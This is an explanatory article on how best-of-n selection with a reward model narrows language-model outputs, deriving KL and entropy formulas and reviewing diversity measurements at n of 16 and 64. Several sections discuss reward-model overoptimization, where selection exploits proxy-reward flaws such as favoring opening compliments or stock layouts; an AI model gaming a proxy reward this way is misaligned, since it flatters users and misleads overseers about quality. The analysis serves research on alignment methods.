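# Loss of output diversity under best-of-n selection with large sample pools

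## Best-of-n selection and the ways its outputs can become alike

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better responses from a language model without changing the model. The model generates n separate responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. Researchers have applied it to summaries, conversation, mathematics and code. A larger n makes selection stricter, which may make the selected responses more alike in layout, phrasing or the opinions they express. Whether this happens, and whether it would be a fault, depends partly on the meaning of "diversity", which covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

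### The procedure

Suppose the prompt is "How can I sleep better?" and n is four. The four responses make up the sample pool (the scores are invented):

| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A paragraph on keeping a fixed bedtime | 0.4 |
| B | A numbered list of five habits | 1.3 |
| C | A question about what keeps the person awake | −0.2 |
| D | A paragraph on giving up afternoon coffee | 0.9 |

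Best-of-4 returns B, the highest-scoring response in the pool. If the pool contained only A and C, it would return A. A second run with a new random seed generates four new responses, so the winner will usually differ too. Doubling every score would not change the winner, since only the order of the scores matters. At n = 1 there is no selection, and the output is an ordinary sample.

The reference model writes the candidates. It has often gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with example answers. The reward model, which scores the candidates, is usually a language model with an extra output that yields a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a judge preferred. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), they most commonly create these pairs by sampling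 several responses from one model and having a human annotator, a reward model or an AI judge pick the preferred and dispreferred ones.

Reward models match human judgement only loosely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one on about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. It picked the same summary as the human label 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts, the kind of text in its training data, and 71.6% of the time for news articles. (Human judges also disagree among themselves, so 100% was never attainable.)

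The score is therefore a proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the gold reward. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They generated 100,000 comparisons labelled by this gold model, trained smaller proxy models on most of them, and tracked both scores as selection became stronger. The gold score rose and then fell, an effect called overoptimization. Quality may not be a single true number, though. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that when judges only compare two responses, nobody observes a numerical true reward. They instead use the win rate, the share of comparisons that a selected response wins against a fresh sample from the reference model,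 counting ties as half.

The same reward model can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the SFT model. The trained model needs only one draw per request, whereas best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged and needs n draws. Because both methods favor responses that the reward model scores highly, Kirk and colleagues compared best-of-16 with RLHF to find out whether differences from the SFT model come from the reward model or from the training algorithm.

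### Three kinds of variety

Variety inside the pool depends on the reference model and on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often unlikely words appear. Selection happens after sampling, so it cannot change this variety. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) calls this variety beam diversity and says that best-of-n reduces it "by definition". That is true only in the trivial sense that best-of-n returns just one response from the pool. It does not establish whether a second run would return something similar.

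Per-prompt diversity answers that question. A researcher repeats the whole procedure K times on one prompt and compares the K winners. For cross-prompt diversity the researcher takes a single winner from each of M prompts and compares those. If D is any measure of how varied a set of responses is, the definitions of Kirk and colleagues come to

$$\text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D(\text{K winners for prompt } i), \qquad \text{cross-prompt} = D(\text{one winner from each prompt}).$$

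Measuring per-prompt diversity under best-of-n takes many samples, because each winner is selected from n samples. With K set at 16 winners per prompt and M at 500 prompts, best-of-16 requires 256 samples per prompt, while best-of-1,000 requires 16,000 per prompt, or eight million in total. This gives researchers a reason to leave the measurement out when n is large, which is when it would be most informative.

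The two quantities can come apart completely. A system that returns one fixed paragraph about sleep and another fixed paragraph about tax has no per-prompt diversity and a fair amount of cross-prompt diversity. The opposite failure is harder to notice. Imagine three runs on the sleep prompt with these winners:

- 1\. Keep a fixed bedtime. 2. Dim the lights at nine.
- 1\. Skip coffee after lunch. 2. Cool the bedroom.
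- 1\. Leave your phone outside. 2. Take a morning walk.

The three share no words apart from "a" and "the", and all three are numbered lists of commands. Selection can easily produce this pattern. Suppose one in five of the reference model's responses is a numbered list and the reward model scores every list above everything else. The winner is then a list whenever the pool contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20% at n = 1, 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16. If the reward model scores all lists equally, the winning lists will still vary in wording as much as the reference model's lists do. A template is a feature of this kind that recurs across many prompts. It may be a layout, a stock phrase such as an opening compliment, or a stance such as declining to take sides.

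### What the measures register

**Type-token ratio** is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. The ratio drops as texts get longer, because writers reuse words. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) found that the drop follows a power law. If vocabulary grew with the square root of length, a text four times as long would score half as much. A reward model that favors longer responses would therefore lower the ratio even if the responses did not become more alike. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) describes a common correction, which is to average the ratio over a moving window of fixed length. But a window shorter than a response mostly measures repetition within that response and reveals little about resemblance between responses. Neither version measures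 similarity in layout or meaning.

**Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** start from the same idea applied to runs of one or more words. (The n in "n-gram" is the length of the run and has nothing to do with the size of the pool.) The older "distinct" score divides the number of different n-grams by the total, and so inherits the length problem. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, changed the denominator:

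$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

N is the number of different tokens (words or pieces of words), C is the total number of tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different tokens expected from C draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522 and a text of 10,000 tokens, the denominator is about 8,530, so the adjusted score is about 17% higher than the old one.

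The correction assumes that all words are equally likely, which is far from true of real text. It worked on film subtitles and Reddit data, but scores still fell with length on Twitter data. The correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of ten dialogue systems from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other.

EAD also stays high when responses paraphrase one another. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowd workers write sets of five replies that either differed in content or put the same content in different words. In one set with low content diversity, the replies to a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull." For dialogue, the plain distinct score had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the intended level of content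 diversity, compared with 0.63 for human raters. The distinct score's correlation reached 0.89 when temperature was the source of the variation.

**One minus mean cosine similarity** comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. A program such as Sentence-BERT turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs. Tevet and Berant measured a correlation of 0.59 on the same content test. When the responses answer different prompts, however, subject matter probably dominates the score, so numbered lists about sleep and tax would count as very different. Embeddings of long responses also lose detail, because each one has to summarise the entire response.

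**NLI diversity** uses a natural language inference model, which classifies a pair of sentences as contradictory, neutral, or such that one entails the other. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) score each contradiction +1, each neutral pair 0 and each entailment −1, then add up the scores over all pairs in both directions. The measure suits differences in stance, at least within a single prompt, because advice to nap contradicts advice never to nap. Different but compatible advice scores 0. Sentences about unrelated subjects should nearly all be neutral too, which limits the measure's use across prompts. The total also depends on the number of responses, since five make 20 ordered pairs and ten make 90. The measure's correlation with content diversity was 0.59, level with embeddings, but it followed changes in temperature less well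 (0.58). For long responses, Kirk and colleagues gave the model single sentences sampled from each response, so that the input was closer to its training data, but this loses how the sentences fit together.

**The share of responses with a named feature** is the simplest measure and the one that detects templates directly. The researcher chooses a feature, such as numbered lists or opening compliments, and counts the responses that have it. The count misses any feature the researcher didn't think to look for. A human or a model has to judge features like "declines to take sides", and either can make mistakes. Longer responses are also more likely to contain any given phrase, so a rising share may partly reflect rising length unless the researcher compares responses of similar length.

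Sensitivity to length is the most troublesome of these weaknesses for best-of-n, because selection can change how long the outputs are. Kirk and colleagues tried their measures on general instruction-following, found no meaningful differences between models, and suspected that the measures are better suited to outputs about a sentence long. Finding no difference on long responses is therefore weak evidence that selection preserved diversity.

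### Small and large budgets

Values of n in the literature run from 2 to 60,000. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* treats 2 to 4 as enough to repair safety lapses caused by watermarking, and measures diversity at n = 2. Kirk and colleagues chose 16 because earlier work had, and because it balanced performance against compute. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) used 64 on mathematics questions, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 75 in robot control. One tutorial, *Reasoning & test-time compute*, reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored 74% on a mathematics competition with a single sample and 93% when OpenAI re-ranked 1,000. Gao and colleagues used up to 1,000, then ran one experiment at 60,000 to test their predictions.

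By these standards 16 or fewer is a small budget, and several hundred is clearly a large one. The border lies somewhere around 64 to 256. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that beyond this range reward-model errors dominate and accuracy levels off or declines. The raw count exaggerates the difference between budgets, though. KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the reference model's, is about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 6 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. A measurement at 16 is therefore some evidence about 1,000, but the trend could reverse in between, as the gold reward is known to do.

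### Why selected responses might converge

Suppose a study finds numbered lists in 20% of responses at n = 1 and in 97% at n = 16. Selection may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Lists may have accompanied the better answers in its training data, so that it now scores lists higher whatever they contain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly attributes the decline in quality at large n to atypical responses entering the pool, which the reward model misjudges because of spurious correlations and thin coverage in training. But errors make outputs alike only if they favour a common feature. Gao and colleagues consider a toy case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selection then favours responses whose noise happens to be high. These need have nothing in common, so a gap between proxy and gold reward does not prove that outputs have converged.

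Lists may also simply be better answers. Mathematics is the clearest case of outputs becoming alike because they are better, since a problem may have one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model is right 30% of the time and the selector is perfect, best-of-10 is right 97% of the time. Nearly every rerun then gives the same answer, and the loss of variety is harmless because the variety came from wrong answers. The loss is harder to judge for advice about sleep, because there are many good answers and a reader might reasonably want to see more than one kind.

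A third possibility is that the reference model's responses were already alike before selection. If 95% of them are lists, best-of-n will return mostly lists at any n unless the reward model scores lists lower. This is likely when the reference model has itself been trained with RLHF, as Kirk and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with SFT suggests. Measuring diversity at n = 1, on the same prompts and at the same temperature, shows how much of the similarity was present before selection.

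Lastly, picking the top response under any fixed ranking concentrates the output, even if the ranking is unrelated to quality. If responses are ranked alphabetically, for example, large pools will return many that begin with "A". If each candidate received a fresh random score instead, the winners would be distributed exactly like ordinary samples at every n. The output narrows because the score is consistent from one run to the next. A gold reward would be consistent too, so some loss of variety would remain even with a perfect reward model.

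## What selection does to a distribution, in mathematics

Selecting by a ranking that stays the same from run to run narrows the output. For a single prompt, elementary probability is enough to calculate by how much. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it applies to both good and bad reward models.

### How likely each response is to win

Give every response y a quantile F(y), the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than y. A response that beats 90% of samples has F = 0.9. Assume for now that no two responses tie and that any single response is very unlikely. Response y wins if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 candidates all score lower. Any of the n draws could produce it, and the rest score lower with probability F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. If π₀(y) is the response's probability under the reference model, its probability of being the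 winner is therefore

$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y).$$

Best-of-n selection multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the response's score percentile written as a fraction. At n = 16, the weight is 0.0005 for a response of median score, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 14 at the 99th. Responses above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and the rest become less likely. At n = 1,000, only the top 0.7% of responses become more likely, and the weight at the 99th percentile falls to 0.044.

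The weight never exceeds n. Best-of-1,000 can make a response up to 1,000 times as likely as it was, so anything the reference model writes once in a billion samples stays very rare. (Retraining can lift this limit: if a model learned to reproduce the winners of best-of-16 exactly, best-of-16 from that model would match best-of-256 from the original.)

The win rate follows from a symmetry argument that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give as intuition in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw n + 1 samples, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each sample is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), or 94.1% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. These are wins in the reward model's ranking, and a human judge might disagree with many of them.

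The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the weight. Since the quantile of an ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's quantile u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The subtracted term arises because winners do not all rank at the very top. Their average log u is −1/n, and the weight contains n − 1 factors of u, so the term equals (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats.

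### Ties and short lists of possible answers

Many papers have quoted this formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For a finite set of responses with distinct scores, the exact probability of returning y is

$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

where F⁻(y) is the probability that a sample scores strictly lower than y. This is the chance that all n candidates score no higher than y, minus the chance that all of them score lower. When y has a tiny reference probability, the difference is almost exactly nFⁿ⁻¹π₀(y), which recovers the earlier formula.

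The formulas for KL divergence and win rate are no longer accurate when the pool contains the same response several times. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most raise the better output's probability from 50% to 100%. The formula, however, gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, since half the fresh samples tie with the winner and a tie counts as half a win.

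With L equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off near log L once n passes L. Beirami and colleagues found something similar with real prompts when they tested Gemma 9B, a Google language model, on a few hand-picked examples, using the response's log-probability as the reward in one run and its shortness in another. On low-entropy prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overestimated the divergence at n of about 20.

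Ties also limit the divergence, even when the tied responses differ. Suppose a program marks mathematics answers as pass or fail, half of them pass, and the system picks at random among the passing candidates. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, even if there are thousands of different passing solutions, because selection removes the failures but leaves the variety among the passes unchanged. If a reward model gave the passing solutions fine-grained scores, selection would favor some of them over others, and the divergence would keep rising as the pool grows.

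The divergence can rise again after levelling off. Another of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five outputs, and the one with the highest reward has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence flattens early, then climbs again around n = 10,000, when the rare output starts to appear in the pool. A plateau between n = 16 and n = 256 therefore doesn't guarantee that the divergence will stay flat at larger n.

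The formula is accurate for long free-form answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, a δ of one in 20 million keeps the error below about 0.1 nats, and any particular page of advice about sleep will usually be much less likely than that. For this reason, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) assumes a continuous distribution, which would be a poor assumption for one-word answers.

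### How close this is to the target of RLHF

RLHF with a KL penalty aims to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A small β means a weak penalty. The distribution that achieves this maximum is

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where r(y) is the score and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As Gui and colleagues point out, this has the same form as best-of-n: the reference probability times a weight that rises with the score. But the weight in best-of-n depends only on rank, whereas the RLHF weight depends on the size of the score. If the top response's score went from 3 to 5 and nothing else changed, best-of-n would behave exactly as before, while the RLHF target would make that response e^(2/β) times as likely relative to the others.

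Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. It is an RLHF target with the quantile F in place of the raw score, so the weight is e^(cF) for some constant c. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below this optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, their formulas give win rates of 94.13% for the optimum and 94.12% for best-of-n.

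A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that any distribution within the same KL limit whose average reward is within ε of the best achievable must be close to the optimal distribution. How close depends on ε times the strength of the tilt (here c, about 17 at n = 16). With the quantile as the reward, best-of-n and the optimum are only about 0.002 nats apart at n = 16, so their diversity must be practically the same, which nearly equal win rates alone would not guarantee.

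This also means that any method that wins 94% of comparisons, not just best-of-n, must narrow the distribution, moving at least about 1.8 nats from the reference model. Some methods move further. Beirami and colleagues analyse one that samples until a response passes a score threshold and returns that response. It needs 2.1 nats to match the 94% win rate of best-of-16.

Ordinary RLHF, however, uses the raw score, which makes the match looser. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The RLHF target shifts the distribution upward and keeps its spread, whereas best-of-1,000 narrows the standard deviation to about 0.35. If both methods move 5.9 nats from the reference model, the RLHF target has an average score of 3.44 and best-of-1,000 an average of 3.24. By the same lemma, they are then about 0.7 nats apart, compared with 0.3 nats at n = 16, which is still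 small relative to the 5.9 nats each has moved.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove that the gap between best-of-n and the RLHF target closes in an idealised case, in which each token is independent of the others, the reward is a sum over tokens, the response is very long and n grows exponentially with its length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the connection to models in which later tokens depend on earlier ones. The two can still differ when there are few possible outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proposes choosing among candidates at random with probabilities that rise with the score, gives an example with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. In that example, ordinary best-of-n differs clearly from the RLHF target until n is about 50.

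Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with the RLHF weighting, which it approximated by reweighting responses already sampled from the reference model. The gold reward grew with the amount of reward-model training data in the same way under both methods. The experiment measured reward, not diversity. It also approximated the ideal target, which a real training run may not reach.

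### How much entropy selection removes

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Call −log π₀(y) the surprisal of a response, so that unlikely responses have high surprisal. The entropy of the reference model is the average surprisal of its samples. For the winners, splitting the logarithm in the definition of entropy gives

$$H(\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\!\left[-\log\pi_0(y)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

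The first term is the average surprisal of the winning responses under the reference model. If a response's score rank is independent of its probability, the winners are on average as surprising as ordinary samples, so the first term equals the reference model's entropy and selection lowers entropy by exactly the KL divergence.

The exponential of entropy is easier to picture than entropy itself. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, interpret it as the number of sides on a fair die with the same uncertainty, which makes it an effective number of responses. Best-of-n divides this number by e^KL, or roughly n/e when n is large, so it shrinks about 6-fold at n = 16 and 370-fold at n = 1,000.

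A 370-fold reduction can still leave an enormous number of effective responses. A 200-token answer with one nat of entropy per token has 200 nats in total, which corresponds to about 7 × 10⁸⁶ effective responses. Best-of-1,000 leaves about 2 × 10⁸⁴, a reduction of about 3% in nats.

| n | KL (nats) | Effective responses shrink by a factor of | Share of 200 nats removed | Share of 36 nats removed |
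|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 368 | 3% | 16% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 22,000 | 5% | 27% |

One nat per token is a reasonable order of magnitude for token entropy. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) measured a mean of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its aligned version (one with further training such as RLHF). Even if those figures were in bits, they would equal 1.03 and 0.67 nats.

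Some aligned models have much less entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman sampled from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and computed a branching factor, the effective number of next tokens the model chooses among. Alignment reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to an entropy of 0.18 nats per token. If it held throughout a 200-token answer, the total would be 36 nats, and best-of-1,000 would remove 16% of it. A 20-token answer would have 3.6 nats, less than the 5.9 that the formula would subtract. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so in that case either the formula no longer holds or the scores are not independent of probability.

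Independence is the weakest assumption here. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) regressed the scores of single-word answers on how common each word is in English. More common words received significantly higher scores from all ten reward models on one prompt, and from seven of the ten on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a response higher when a particular language model assigns it an unusually high probability compared with a panel of other models. It found evidence of this bias for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in preference datasets. If a reward model gives higher scores to text that is typical of the reference model, the selected responses are less surprising than ordinary samples, and entropy falls by more than the KL divergence.

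Even a weak correlation between score and log-probability could lower entropy by more than the KL term does. Suppose the log-probabilities of 200-token answers have a standard deviation of 14 nats, as they would if the tokens were independent with a standard deviation of one nat each. If score and log-probability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the winners of best-of-1,000 would average about 9 nats higher in log-probability than ordinary samples. Total entropy would then fall by 15 nats, instead of the 6 from the KL term alone.

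Length can have the opposite effect. Longer responses usually have higher surprisal because they contain more tokens. If a reward model favours length and the selected responses are 20 tokens longer on average, their surprisal increases by about 20 nats, at one nat per token. Total entropy could then rise under selection even as one layout or stock phrase became dominant. The 6-fold and 370-fold figures are therefore best treated as a baseline for a reward model with no preference for likely, unlikely, short or long text.

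### When one feature always wins

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt open with a compliment, and the reward model scores every such response above all the rest. By the same calculation as for numbered lists earlier, the probability that the selected response opens with a compliment is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and over 99.9% at n = 1,000. A study at n = 16 would therefore greatly underestimate how often a system running at n = 1,000 opens with a compliment.

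In general, if responses with a feature always outscore those without it, nearly all selected responses will have the feature once n is several times larger than 1/p, where p is the fraction of ordinary samples that have it. If one response in a million had the feature, best-of-1,000 would return it at most 0.1% of the time, however highly the reward model scored it.

If 1% of responses open with a compliment, making all of them do so shifts the distribution by log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-1,000 shifts it by 5.9 nats in total, which leaves only 1.3 for choosing among the responses that open with a compliment. A pool of 1,000 contains about ten of these, and the reward model picks the best of the ten. If answers start with 200 nats of variation, however, about 194 remain, provided score and probability are otherwise unrelated. Reruns would all open with a compliment but still differ in almost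 every sentence after the first.

The KL divergence limits how much the distribution can change, but it doesn't show which features of the responses are affected. The same 4.6 nats could come from more compliments, more numbered layouts or more refusals to take sides. Gui and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned models on dialogue and summaries. Some methods nearly doubled the average response length, and the estimated KL divergence reflected such changes poorly.

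### When a feature only gets a bonus

Reward models rarely put one feature above everything else. A more realistic case is that a response with the template scores somewhat higher on average but can still lose to a good response without it. Let scores without the template follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the template add a bonus δ to the mean. Among responses that score exactly t, the odds of finding the template are its odds in the reference model multiplied by the ratio of the two score densities:

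$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{e^{-(t-\delta)^2/2}}{e^{-t^2/2}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\delta t-\delta^2/2}.$$

The same holds for a winner that scores t, since the other candidates only need to score below t, with or without the template. Larger pools produce higher winning scores. The median maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.72, and for 1,000 and 10,000 draws it is 3.20 and 3.81. If 10% of ordinary samples have the template and the bonus is 1, winners with those scores have the template about 27%, 62% and 75% of the time. (The bonus itself raises the winning scores a little, so the shares over whole pools are somewhat higher, at roughly 34%, 71% and 83%.)

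The share of winners with the template grows much more slowly than it would for a feature that always wins. The maximum of normal draws rises by only 0.6 when the pool grows from 1,000 to 10,000, so reaching 95% with these numbers would take a pool of about four million. A partial bonus can therefore leave a large minority of winners without the template at any n developers would realistically use.

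The bonus has nearly the same effect in the RLHF target. There it multiplies the template's odds by e^(δ/β), so 1/β plays the role that t − δ/2 plays in selection. Weakening the KL penalty in training therefore amplifies the same small preference as enlarging the pool in best-of-n.

### When a feature has more variable scores

A template can spread without any bonus if its scores vary more. Suppose responses that take a strong position on a disputed question are sometimes brilliant and sometimes awful, while cautious ones are reliably decent. Small pools will often be won by a good cautious response. In large pools the winner comes from the extreme upper end, where the more variable type dominates. If the template's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its odds at a winning score of t become

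$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With the template again in 10% of ordinary samples, and all other responses at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the shares are:

| Scores of template responses | Winner scores 1.72 (typical at n = 16) | Winner scores 3.20 (n = 1,000) | Winner scores 3.81 (n = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 27% | 62% | 75% |
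| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 14% | 56% | 81% |
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1.5 | 10% | 37% | 63% |

In the middle row, a score of 3.81 is 2.54 standard deviations above the mean for template responses, and about one in 180 of them scores that high or higher. For ordinary responses, the same score is 3.81 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 14,400 reaches it. Ordinary responses are nine times as common in the pool, but a template response is about 80 times more likely to score that high.

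The bottom row shows how extrapolating from small pools can fail. The template lowers the average score by half a point, and its share among winners at n = 16 is about the same as in ordinary samples, but at n = 10,000 most winners have it. A researcher who compared average scores with and without the template would conclude that the reward model penalises it, and one who counted winners at n = 16 would find almost no effect. Real scores are not exactly normal, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the upper tail, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the spread of scores within each type of response clearly matters at large n, and averages don't measure it.

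### The same results with a perfect reward model

None of these calculations assumes that the reward model makes mistakes. Gui and colleagues define the reward as the true quality of a response, so their results describe selection by a perfect judge. Opening compliments would come to dominate the selected answers at the same rate whether they improved every answer or the reward model overrated them. Likewise, the table would be the same whether the extra variability of strong positions came from real differences in quality or from erratic scoring.

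Even the alphabetical ranking mentioned earlier would move best-of-1,000 output by the same 5.9 nats as a perfect judge, provided there are no ties and each response is very unlikely. If neither ranking is related to probability, entropy falls by that amount in both cases. Researchers therefore cannot detect exploitation from a fall in entropy alone. They have to find out which features have become more common and whether a better judge also prefers the responses that have them.

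## Diversity measured on selected responses

If scores are unrelated to probability, best-of-16 should cut the effective number of responses to a prompt about sixfold, and best-of-1,000 about 370-fold. Few studies have measured the diversity of real best-of-n outputs. Those on text cover n of 2, 16 and 64, and all of them compare selected responses from different prompts. They did not measure best-of-n diversity among responses to the same prompt, which the sixfold and 370-fold figures describe.

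### Reddit summaries at n = 16

Kirk and colleagues made the fullest measurement, which is also an early one. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B language model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and used the same reward model for RLHF and for best-of-16 selection from the SFT model. They took one summary per post from each system for 500 posts and measured cross-prompt diversity with EAD, embeddings and NLI.

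RLHF scored slightly lower than SFT on the EAD and embedding measures, while best-of-16 scored about the same as SFT or higher. The systems did not differ meaningfully on NLI. Because best-of-16 and RLHF used the same reward model, Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone cannot explain RLHF's lower cross-prompt diversity.

That conclusion would be firmer if the two methods had moved equally far from the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues set the KL penalty (β = 0.05) to balance performance against overoptimization, so RLHF may have moved much further than the 1.8 nats of best-of-16. Best-of-16 did not produce worse summaries, though. In GPT-4 comparisons with reference summaries, it won more often than RLHF on both Reddit posts and news articles.

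Selection could raise diversity across prompts if the reward model gives higher scores to specific detail, a possibility Kirk and colleagues did not test. The summary "I need advice about my girlfriend" would fit hundreds of Reddit posts, whereas a summary that mentions her moving to Denver with the dog fits only one. Choosing the specific summary makes summaries of different posts less alike. It could also make repeated summaries of the same post more alike, since they would all mention Denver and the dog. Cross-prompt diversity could therefore stay stable even when per-prompt diversity falls sharply.

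The sampling temperature is uncertain too. Kirk and colleagues drew best-of-n candidates at a temperature of 0.7 but describe sampling at 1 for the diversity tests. If best-of-16 ran at 0.7 and SFT at 1, the lower temperature should have made the selected responses less varied, and selection may have raised cross-prompt diversity by more than the plots show. Unselected SFT samples at 0.7 would separate the effect of temperature from that of selection, but the plots include only one SFT condition.

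### The same test at n = 64

In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues report the test on five models from OPT, an older Meta family, ranging from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Here they used n = 64, which moves the distribution about 3.2 nats. They trained each model on roughly half of the Reddit data and averaged the scores over three ways of dividing it (by post length, sentiment and forum).

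| Cross-prompt measure | SFT, range over five sizes | Best-of-64, range over five sizes | Drop at a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.86–0.87 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.01 |
| Embeddings | 0.73–0.74 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.01–0.03 |
| NLI | 0.28–0.38 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.01–0.09 |

Kirk and colleagues say the trends are the same as for LLaMA, but best-of-64 scores below SFT in all 15 comparisons (three measures at five model sizes). The comparisons are not independent, because the three measures use the same summaries. If we count only the five model sizes, best-of-64 would score lower at all five by chance about once in 32 times. Thirteen of the 15 gaps are 0.03 or less, and a difference in temperature (0.7 versus 1) might produce gaps of that size without selection.

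The small drop in diversity at n = 64, after parity at n = 16, could be the start of a trend, or it could equally reflect the change from LLaMA to OPT or the smaller training sets.

RLHF did not reliably lower cross-prompt diversity in the OPT models either. In the 125-million-parameter model, it reduced the embedding score from 0.73 to 0.63. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the published scores for RLHF and SFT are identical on all three measures, and best-of-64 is slightly less diverse than both. The identical scores fit poorly with Kirk and colleagues' remark that RLHF models are consistently less diverse on the embedding measure, so one of the columns may contain a copying error.

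### Per-prompt diversity, measured only for RLHF and SFT

For per-prompt diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of the 500 posts at a temperature of 1. With LLaMA 7B, RLHF scored far below SFT on EAD and embeddings, though again not on NLI. The scores for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters show how large the difference can be:

| Per-prompt measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 |
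| Embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 |

An embedding score of 0.06 means that pairs of summaries of the same post had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so the trained model was writing nearly the same summary every time.

Kirk and colleagues published no such scores for best-of-n. They concentrated on RLHF because the cost of best-of-n keeps most developers from using it.

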